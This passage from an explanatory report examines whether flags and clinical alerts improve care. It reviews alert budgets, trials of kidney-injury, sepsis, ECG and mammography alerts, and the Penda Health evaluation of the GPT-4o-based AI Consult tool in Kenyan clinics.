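Strom called this pair of drugs "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". A typical hallucination flag is based on much weaker evidence. If software stopped doctors from signing a note until they resolved every flag, and 70% of flags were false, most of the delays would be for correct notes. Doctors in a hurry could also get past the block by deleting the flagged sentence, whether or not it was true. A block makes sense only if the error could do serious harm, the flag is very likely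 to be right, and the doctor can quickly override the block in an emergency.

### Changing who sees the flag, and when

Pharmacists can handle flags in place of doctors, but they may spend most of their time confirming that the doctor was right. At the teaching hospital with the very severe interaction alerts, pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, or about one for every 40 reviews.

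In Tang and colleagues' hospital, pharmacists saw only prescriptions that a doctor had justified in writing. They disapproved of 220 of the 1,089 they decided on (20%), and doctors accepted 160 of those disapprovals. This filtering probably explains part of the higher rate. But if a pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, as happened in about a fifth of the cases sent to them, the software let the prescription through. Such a short time limit can turn a referral into automatic approval when the pharmacist is busy.

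When a flag appears may matter as much as who receives it. Doctors in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites evidence that tools work when they intervene at the time of the decision. For a scribe's draft, that is when the doctor reads it before signing.

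Clinicians respond more to a flag that interrupts them than to one in a sidebar. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found this for reminders about helping patients stop smoking, and it also suggests showing an alert no more than two or three times per visit.

### A daily flag budget

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) says the best number of alerts is unknown. It cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each. In that time a clinician can close a window but can't compare a drug with the pharmacy record. A clinic can still set a rough limit on the number of flags, based on how long each one takes and the number at which response rates seem to fall.

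Suppose a doctor signs 20 AI drafts a day, can spare 12 minutes for flags and needs two minutes for each. That is enough time for six flags a day, but the doctor may not be able to pay attention to that many. In Murad and colleagues' study, doctors' responses to alerts did not decline until they had seen about 333 in 90 days, or between five and six per working day, assuming 60 working days. If this doctor already gets three other alerts a day, that limit leaves room for two flags.

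Flagging two of 20 drafts a day means flagging the riskiest 10%. In the earlier recalibration example, those drafts had a risk of at least 20% and the next 200 in 1,000 had a risk of 5%, so the clinic needs a threshold between the two, say 10%. The rule based only on the drawbacks and benefits of a single flag gave a threshold of 1.25%, which would flag 300 of every 1,000 drafts, or six a day.

With six flags a day, the doctor would see nine alerts in total, or about 540 in 90 days. The odds that Murad and colleagues report fall from 1.12 at the alert total for two flags a day to 0.71 at the total for six. If the correction rate is 0.60 at two flags a day and its odds fall in the same proportion, the rate would be about 0.49 at six.

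| Per 1,000 drafts (50 working days) | Two flags a day | Six flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10% | 1.25% |
| Wrong drafts flagged, out of 50 | 33 | 43 |
| Correction rate | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Repairs after a flag | 20 | 21 |
| Repairs without a flag, at a catch rate of 0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total repairs | 23 | 22 |
| Minutes spent on flags | 200 | 600 |

The extra 200 flags do not improve the notes. However, the estimated drop in the correction rate comes from a depression reminder. If the rate stayed at 0.60, six flags a day would lead to about 27 repairs.

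The budget also depends on how many alerts the doctor gets from other software. If the hospital removed two of the doctor's three other daily alerts, the same doctor would have room for four flags.

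## What trials of clinical alerts found about patient outcomes

A clinician can respond to a warning without the patient benefiting. Researchers test for a benefit by comparing the health of patients whose clinicians got an alert with that of similar patients whose clinicians got none. The tests of hallucination flags described so far counted edits, so the evidence on health comes from alerts about patients, such as a warning that someone's kidneys are failing. Like a flag-only detector, these alerts report a problem and leave a person to decide what to do.

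### How much decision support changes

The largest overview, *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020), pooled 122 controlled trials with 1.2 million patients. The trials tested clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians warnings or advice about a particular patient. Without the software, a median of 39.4% of patients received the care it would have recommended. The software raised that share by an average of 5.8 percentage points, so more than half of patients still did not receive that care.

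Only 30 trials reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as reaching a blood pressure target, bleeding or dying. The median improvement across these trials was 0.3 percentage points.

A small improvement in outcomes is about what one would expect. Suppose the recommended care prevents a bad outcome in one of every 20 patients who receive it. If an alert gets that care to 5.8 more patients in every 100, it will prevent about 0.3 bad outcomes per 100 patients. A trial would need about 280,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the rate of bad outcomes from 20% to 19.7%. Most trials of alerts have a few thousand, so a negative result can rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

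Results also varied widely around the average. In the top quarter of trials, the share of patients getting recommended care rose by 10 to 62 percentage points. Kwan and colleagues looked for features that might explain the variation. Systems that made clinicians give a reason for declining the advice did 4.8 points better than others, and systems that let clinicians act on the advice from within the alert did 4.4 points better. But the final statistical model included neither feature. It included only paediatric settings and low initial use of the recommended care, and accounting for those two did not reduce the variation. Kwan and colleagues conclude that achieving worthwhile improvements is still "largely a case of trial and error".

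### Kidney injury alerts

Acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms of its own and often goes unnoticed, but a routine blood test reveals it. It therefore seems ideal for an alert, and researchers have tested alerts for it more thoroughly than most other clinical alerts.

*Automated, electronic alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Shashaty and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in which software paged the doctor and pharmacist of 1,201 patients and sent no alerts for another 1,192. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, the alerts didn't change how clinicians managed the condition or reduce deaths, dialysis or worsening of the injury. Medical Xpress' *Electronic alerts may do more harm than good for kidney patients* (2015) quotes Wilson's explanation that the team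 gave clinicians the tool and "didn't teach them how to use it".

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports the next trial, which was larger and used an alert that was harder to miss. The trial enrolled 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of them, a pop-up with a menu of tests appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's chart. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the control group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury.

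False alerts can't explain this result. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients were wrongly identified as having a kidney injury, because of laboratory errors, so the positive predictive value was 99.8%. But the alert changed clinicians' behavior only slightly. They recorded the injury in 70% of charts in the alert group and 63% in the control group, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38% and 35% of patients, respectively. No treatment has been proven to halt the condition in general, so even a doctor who took the alert seriously had no obvious next step.

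At the two hospitals that don't train doctors, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the control group (8.6%). The control group's rate matched the death rate at those hospitals two years before the trial, which suggests that the alert group was the unusual one. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap but didn't remove it. The researchers also checked extra fluids, drug exposure, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts, but none of these explained the deaths.

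The extra deaths in the alert group at the two non-teaching hospitals could well be due to chance too. The researchers had planned to compare individual hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. At the four teaching hospitals, fewer patients died in the alert group (7.9%) than in the control group (9.0%), and across all six the rate was 8.9% in both. If the alerts killed patients at two hospitals, the same data suggest that they saved some at the other four. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis, though they write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". They suggest that an alert could distract clinicians from more important care or push them to act when no action is needed, which could happen even when the alert is correct.

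### Alerts that name an action

*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) later tested an alert that urged doctors to stop a specific drug. The trial enrolled 5,060 patients with a kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that might make it worse.

| Drug | Stopped within a day, no alert | Stopped within a day, alert | Guidelines on stopping it |
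|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 79% | 82% | Strongly recommend it |
| Blood pressure drugs that act on a kidney hormone system | 62% | 71% | Say to consider it |
| Acid reducers (proton pump inhibitors) | 17% | 22% | Don't address it |

The advice was soundest for the painkillers, but most doctors were already following it, so the alert made the least relative difference there. The alert made a larger relative difference for the blood pressure drugs, though stopping those may do as much harm as good, and patients taking them did no better with the alert.

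Overall, 23.1% of the alert group died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 25.3% of the control group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it is too large to come from stopping drugs alone. The alert led doctors to stop a drug in about 5 more patients per 100, so stopping it would have to have prevented a bad outcome in more than 40% of those patients, when only a quarter of all patients had one. Patients on acid reducers did significantly better with the alert, but the researchers estimated that only about 11% of that benefit came from stopping the drug. The rest could have come from other changes in care or from luck.

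In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Aklilu, Menez and colleagues replaced the standard message with specialist advice. Within an hour of each alert, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed the case and wrote recommendations on tests, fluids and drugs. They did this for all 4,003 patients, but the software delivered the advice for only a random half.

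This design measures something like the unaided catch rate, since it shows how often doctors take the recommended action without being told. They carried out 24.3% of the recommendations they never saw and 33.8% of those they received. Patients averaged 3.6 recommendations each, so the advice led to roughly one extra action for every three patients. Outcomes didn't improve. In the group whose doctors got the advice, 19.8% of patients died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 18.4% in the other group.

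Perhaps the advice came too late, since the blood test detects an injury that has already begun. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning score to find 180 patients at high risk before any injury appeared. For half of them, a kidney specialist examined the patient and spoke to the ward team within six hours. Kidney injury developed in 42% of that group and 36% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

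The ward teams fully followed only 41% of the specialists' early recommendations about drugs, fluids and blood pressure support. When patients in the control group saw a specialist in the ordinary way, usually because an injury had appeared, the teams followed 68%. The second figure is based on only 22 recommendations, but it makes sense that advice seems less urgent while the patient's kidneys still work.

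Early warnings can prevent kidney injury when they change care a lot. Churpek and colleagues describe BigpAK-2, a trial of 1,180 surgical patients whose urine contained a marker of kidney stress. In the intervention group, 47% of patients received a full package of preventive care, compared with 5% of the control group. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 14.4% of the intervention group and 22.3% of the control group. The 42-point difference in care is about seven times the average difference in Kwan and colleagues' review.

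Pooled results for kidney alerts are mostly discouraging. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies and found no clear effect on deaths (a relative risk of 0.96, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.03). Dialysis was 16% more common with alerts, which could mean better or unnecessary treatment. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, which reports another randomised trial, counts 10 earlier non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, of which 7 found that patients benefited, but the three earlier randomised trials were much less favourable.

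### Sepsis and sudden deterioration

Sepsis is a better candidate for an alert because its treatments, chiefly antibiotics and fluids, work better when given early. Much of the evidence on sepsis alerts is observational. In the best-known study (Adams et al., 2022), sepsis patients at five US hospitals were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians can confirm an alert quickly when the case is obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway.

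The strongest evidence comes from the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024). The trial covered about 60,000 patients on 45 wards. All the wards started with the alert hidden, and every two months another five, in random order, began to show it. Unlike Epic's sepsis model, the alert used a simple rule. It appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. According to NEJM Clinician, the alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who had been trained to respond and were expected to acknowledge it and document what they did.

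After statistical adjustment, patients were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alert was visible (interval 7% to 23%). Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids about twice as often. But cardiac arrest calls, new dialysis and infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile* increased.

The size of the benefit is open to dispute. A critique in Sensible Medicine points out that the unadjusted difference in deaths was small and that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. Adjustment was also difficult because visible alerts became more common as the trial went on and the pandemic arrived partway through. The trial's *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some wards switched to treating COVID-19 patients. SCREEN is still much better evidence than a comparison of fast and slow responders, because each ward got the alert at a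 randomly assigned time.

Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied a more general warning at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. Their software estimated each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. When the risk was high, it alerted a team of remote nurses, who reviewed the patient's record and, if they were concerned, called a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assessed the patient and worked out a plan with the doctor. Ward staff never had to deal with alerts the remote nurses dismissed.

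After adjustment, patients whose risk crossed the threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days where the programme was running. The hospitals adopted it one after another in a non-random order, so other improvements in care could explain some of the difference.

An alert of this kind doesn't have to be very accurate. Stanford Hospital set the threshold of its deterioration model where the positive predictive value and sensitivity were both about 20%, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. The alert prompted the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. The study found that patients just above the threshold had fewer emergencies and transfers to intensive care than the trend among patients just below it would predict. Transfers are weaker evidence than deaths, though, because they depend partly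 on decisions by the clinicians who got the alert.

### Warnings from electrocardiograms

In 2024, Lin and colleagues published a randomised trial of an AI that used electrocardiograms (ECGs) to estimate patients' risk of death and warned the doctor in charge when the risk was high. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group. With 15,965 patients split roughly evenly between the groups, that is about 55 fewer deaths. The difference was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose risk of death fell by about 31%. This was the only randomised trial in the review with a mortality benefit as its main result.

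The warning indicated that the patient might die, but it didn't give a diagnosis or recommend a treatment. Patients with high-risk ECGs in the intervention group then received more intensive care. That is a plausible explanation for the benefit, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the results, and a single trial is limited evidence.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a similar trial of a more specific warning, which an AI gave when it found signs that a patient's heart was pumping weakly. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in about 1.5% of the intervention group and 1.1% of the control group. They ordered ultrasound scans of the heart, the usual next step, for about the same share of patients in both groups (17.1% and 17.3%), so the warning may have helped them choose which patients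 to scan. Death rates were also similar, at 4.3% and 4.5%.

### Mammography

Imaging differs from the other cases because a radiologist is already looking for the problem when the software marks it. The radiologist's situation is therefore closer to that of a doctor reading an AI draft with flags.

Early computer-aided detection software marked suspicious spots on a mammogram and left the decision to the radiologist. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was diagnosed between screenings. With the marks, the radiologists caught 42% of cancers instead of 32%, but they would also have called back 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. The software had marked at least one spot on 82% of the healthy women's mammograms.

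Cancers made up a quarter of the cases in that test. In ordinary screening, perhaps 2 women in 1,000 have a cancer of the kind radiologists miss. At the rates seen in the test, screening 5,000 women would detect one extra cancer and lead to about 350 extra callbacks.

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms did worse in studies of real screening. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues compared US clinics before and after they adopted it. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the small rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues reported on more than 600,000 digital mammograms. Radiologists found the same number of cancers per 1,000 women with the software as without it. Those who read some mammograms with the software and others without it had lower sensitivity when they used it, perhaps because they paid less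 attention to areas it hadn't marked.

The Swedish MASAI trial used a much better detector and also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI sent the highest-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them.

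| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The last row amounts to about 82 women against 93, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was not worse, and it did. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found a 44% cut in reading work. The trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of moving the second reader to the riskiest scans, and it hasn't measured whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

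For a hospital with a hallucination detector, reallocating pharmacists' time may be more useful than alerting doctors. If pharmacists can check only one AI-written note in ten, the hospital can use the detector to choose which ones, even if the doctor never sees a flag.

### Why some alerts helped and others did not

An alert can help a patient only if a treatment exists and there is still time to give it. An alert is probably also more helpful if it names an action and a particular person has to respond. The table compares the main alerts, except mammography, on these four points.

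| Alert | Effective treatment | Early enough | Named an action | Someone assigned to respond | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney pop-up, 2021 | None in general | After injury began | Optional tests | No | None overall, possible harm |
| Kidney drug alert, 2023 | Doubtful for two of three drugs | After injury began | Yes | No | Not significant |
| Kidney specialists' advice, 2024 | Limited | After injury began | Yes | To advise, not to act | None |
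| Early kidney consultation, 2026 | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | To advise, not to act | None |
| Sepsis screening (SCREEN) | Yes | Probably | Suggested responses | Nurse and doctor | Fewer deaths |
| Remote nurses (Escobar) | Depends on the cause | Yes | After a nurse's review | Yes | Fewer deaths, not randomised |
| ECG warning (Lin) | Depends on the cause | Probably | No | Doctor in charge | Fewer deaths |

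Naming an action wasn't enough in the kidney trials, and Lin and colleagues' warning seems to have worked without naming one. An early alert wasn't enough in Churpek and colleagues' study. The clearest difference was who had to respond. The kidney pop-up reached a median of seven clinicians per patient, any of whom could assume that another would deal with it. In the three programmes with fewer deaths, the alert went to people who were clearly responsible for the patient or for responding to the alert.

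This pattern is a fairly weak inference across trials. The trials covered different illnesses, and none tested the same alert with and without an assigned responder. Several entries in the table are judgement calls made with the results already known. Kidney injury may be harder to treat than sepsis, in which case assigning a responder to the 2021 pop-up would have made no difference.

Differences in design could also play a part, though probably a minor one. The kidney trials randomised individual patients, while SCREEN switched whole wards. A doctor in the kidney trials could therefore learn from the alerts and treat the control group better too. But Wilson and colleagues looked for signs of such learning and found none, and Lin and colleagues found a benefit even though they also randomised individual patients.

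The pooled analyses don't establish whether adding care recommendations to alerts improves outcomes. Chen and colleagues found that kidney injuries were 15% less likely to worsen when alerts came with recommendations, and that this differed significantly from the result for alerts alone. However, only five studies measured worsening. Four of them, including two that were not randomised, paired alerts with recommendations, so the result for alerts alone came only from the 2021 pop-up trial.

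### How far this applies to flags on AI text

A flag on AI text has some advantages over a kidney alert. A doctor who knows the patient takes amlodipine can remove the error completely by correcting the note, but cannot simply correct a failing kidney. A flag that appears before the doctor signs is also early enough, provided nobody has acted on the draft. The doctor who signs the note is an obvious person to respond, although responsibility may be less clear when several people use the same chart summary.

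The weak point is what doctors do after an alert. A bare flag, like the 2021 kidney pop-up, reports a problem and leaves the doctor to work out what to do. Doctors ignored about two thirds of the kidney specialists' recommendations, even though these were specific and came from colleagues. They might respond better to a flag on their own note, because they would only have to correct the note, not change a treatment, but we can't tell from these trials.

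Flags also offer a smaller possible benefit per patient. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, a detector with a correction rate of 0.6 led to 11 extra repairs. If one uncorrected error in 50 harms a patient, those repairs prevent harm to about 0.2 patients. If 5% of patients have a bad outcome for any reason, a trial would need roughly 15 million drafts in each group to detect that difference. A hospital will therefore have to judge most detectors by the errors people correct, weighted by how much harm each error could do.

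That makes the possible harm in the 2021 trial harder to dismiss. A hospital that counts only corrections wouldn't notice if flags drew doctors' attention away from sicker patients. Researchers can miss harm at a few sites even when they count deaths. In the kidney pop-up trial, for example, the safety board's interim checks combined all six hospitals. The trial of AI Consult, a tool that warns clinicians in Kenya about possible mistakes, is a closer guide to AI-written warnings because it measured patient outcomes as well as clinicians' actions.

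## A test of AI-written warnings in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult checks clinicians' work at Penda Health's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a one-year internship and often has no senior colleague to consult. As the clinical officer types, OpenAI's GPT-4o language model reads the record and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The model also gives a reason for the colour and suggests an action, but the clinician decides what to do.

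OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) shows a typical case. A clinician had diagnosed only tonsillitis, although the patient's blood test showed anaemia. AI Consult pointed out the low haemoglobin and recommended looking for the cause, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

AI Consult flags clinicians' errors, not hallucinations, and its warnings include advice, so they are more helpful than a bare hallucination flag. If clinicians often ignore AI Consult, they could easily ignore a detector that only flags hallucinations even more often. But unlike most alerts in earlier trials, AI Consult's warnings are written by AI and cover almost any kind of mistake.

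### The version clinicians had to open

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians mostly used it for difficult or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar, so it missed errors they didn't suspect.

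In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had asked for advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The advice contained hallucinations in 3.4% of visits. Some were wrongly expanded abbreviations, as when the model read "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision". In 115 visits (7.8%), the model made a potentially harmful recommendation, though follow-up reviews found no patient who was harmed as a result.

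The study's most worrying finding is that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The 58% is the share of harmful recommendations that appeared at least partly in the final notes (67 of 115). The 22% matches the share of visits in which the advice removed or reduced the risk, among those where the clinician's first notes raised a safety concern (118 of 547). When Agweyu and colleagues audited the most serious harmful recommendations, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice takes work. The gap may exist mostly because clinicians tend to leave their notes as they are.

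### Tuning the timing and the thresholds

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adjusted it.

Timing was the first difficulty. Penda tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, and clicks elsewhere. But acknowledging a red alert also counted as leaving a field, so it set off another check of notes that the clinician was still writing, and sometimes another red alert. Penda's engineers removed that trigger.

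Some problems appeared only in real clinics. With many clinicians using the software at once, responses became too slow to be useful, and Penda had to rework the code to get the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up their visits late, so a patient might already have collected the medicine by the time the warning appeared. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

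Penda set the thresholds by putting examples of red, yellow and green cases in the model's instructions. It kept missing vital signs as a red alert, since a clinician can't choose tests sensibly without them. It relaxed the rule on missing patient history, which had triggered too many red alerts. According to OpenAI, the software also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Penda added the green tick later because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was coming.

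These changes didn't remove every false flag. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything and couldn't keep medicine down.

### The "left in red" rate

To see whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last response in any category was red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the model checks the record again and usually returns yellow or green. If a visit is left in red, the clinician didn't see the alert, didn't read it or chose not to act on it.

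Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool recorded the alerts they would have received without showing them. At the start, the left-in-red rate was 35–40% in both groups, and over the first month it was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and thought most were good, so poor advice wasn't the main reason the rate stayed high.

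One death that month was of an infant who had come in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet displaying reliably.

From March, Penda tried to get more clinicians to respond to the warnings. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly coaching. Managers praised clinicians who used it well, and each clinician was shown their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their peers. Many were surprised by their rank. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others.

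Clinicians in the AI group also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of their visits in which the first response in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group stayed at 45–50%. This suggests that clinicians in the AI group were learning to avoid common mistakes.

These figures give a rough correction rate. By the end, 35% of visits in the AI group started red and 20% finished red, so clinicians cleared at least 15 of every 35, or 43%. Clinicians who saw no alerts cleared at least 11–20% while finishing their notes as usual, which is roughly an unaided catch rate.

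This measure is weak because the model grades the response to its own alert. A clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by writing more, without treating the patient differently, and ranking clinicians on the measure encourages that. Some evidence suggests that the colours do track errors in diagnosis and treatment. Independent physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. For treatment, the rates were 68%, 54% and 34%. Error rates for the choice of tests did not differ by colour. A clinician could also clear every red alert and still make many mistakes, since a third of the visits left in green for treatment contained an error.

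### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues measured the effect on care by having 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The full study covered 39,849 visits, though the paper's tables add up to 39,579, apparently because someone transposed two digits.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began | Visits needed to avoid one error, after coaching began |
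|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 14 |

Coaching probably helped, but the table doesn't prove it. For treatment errors, the 95% intervals for the two periods overlap (−3% to 11% and 7% to 18%), and Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts during the first month.

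The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. If the tool caused the whole difference, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error they avoided. They also avoided other kinds of error, so the figure is lower when all errors are counted.

UCSF's *Editor's Pick* cautions that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the results. The published figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. With rates this high, many of the errors were probably minor. The physicians agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error, although random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one.

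A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. A fuller note can earn a better rating for the same care, and the largest improvement was in history and examination, where writing more helps most. A stronger check uses doctors on site and laboratory tests, as Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

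### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, Penda's clinics began a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

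The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

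The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

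The raw count therefore leans slightly against AI Consult, while the adjusted result leans towards it. This can happen when the two groups are unevenly spread across clinics, as they were here. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
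|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for clinic compares patients within the same clinic. Adjusting for clinician also reduces the influence of any clinician who saw many patients and had many failures.

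The adjusted figure is the better estimate for this reason, but a result that changes direction with adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that wasn't statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted fall in the odds of failure, and the AI group had eight more failures before adjustment. The estimates for individual clinics favoured AI Consult at 14 of 16, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the model pulls each clinic's result towards the average of all of them.

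### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 of them (92%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The 92% measures the quality of the advice, not how often a red alert flagged a real problem (its positive predictive value), because advice can be safe and sensible even when the clinician's original plan was fine.

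Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel then judged whether each response was justified. Only one reading of the counts in the paper's flow diagram is consistent.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Responses the panel considered justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 |

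Reviewers of drug alerts have often found that doctors were right to override them, but here the panel thought clinicians were right to ignore the advice only 8% of the time. A newer model would probably write better alerts than GPT-4o, but physicians already approve of nine in ten, so better advice can't solve most of the problem.

The correction rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to about 0.77, depending on how often clinicians who partly followed an alert fixed the important part. The panel considered only 15% of the partial responses justified, which points towards the lower end. This is discouraging for a bare hallucination flag, even though a note is easier to correct than a treatment plan.

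### Why better notes did not lead to fewer treatment failures

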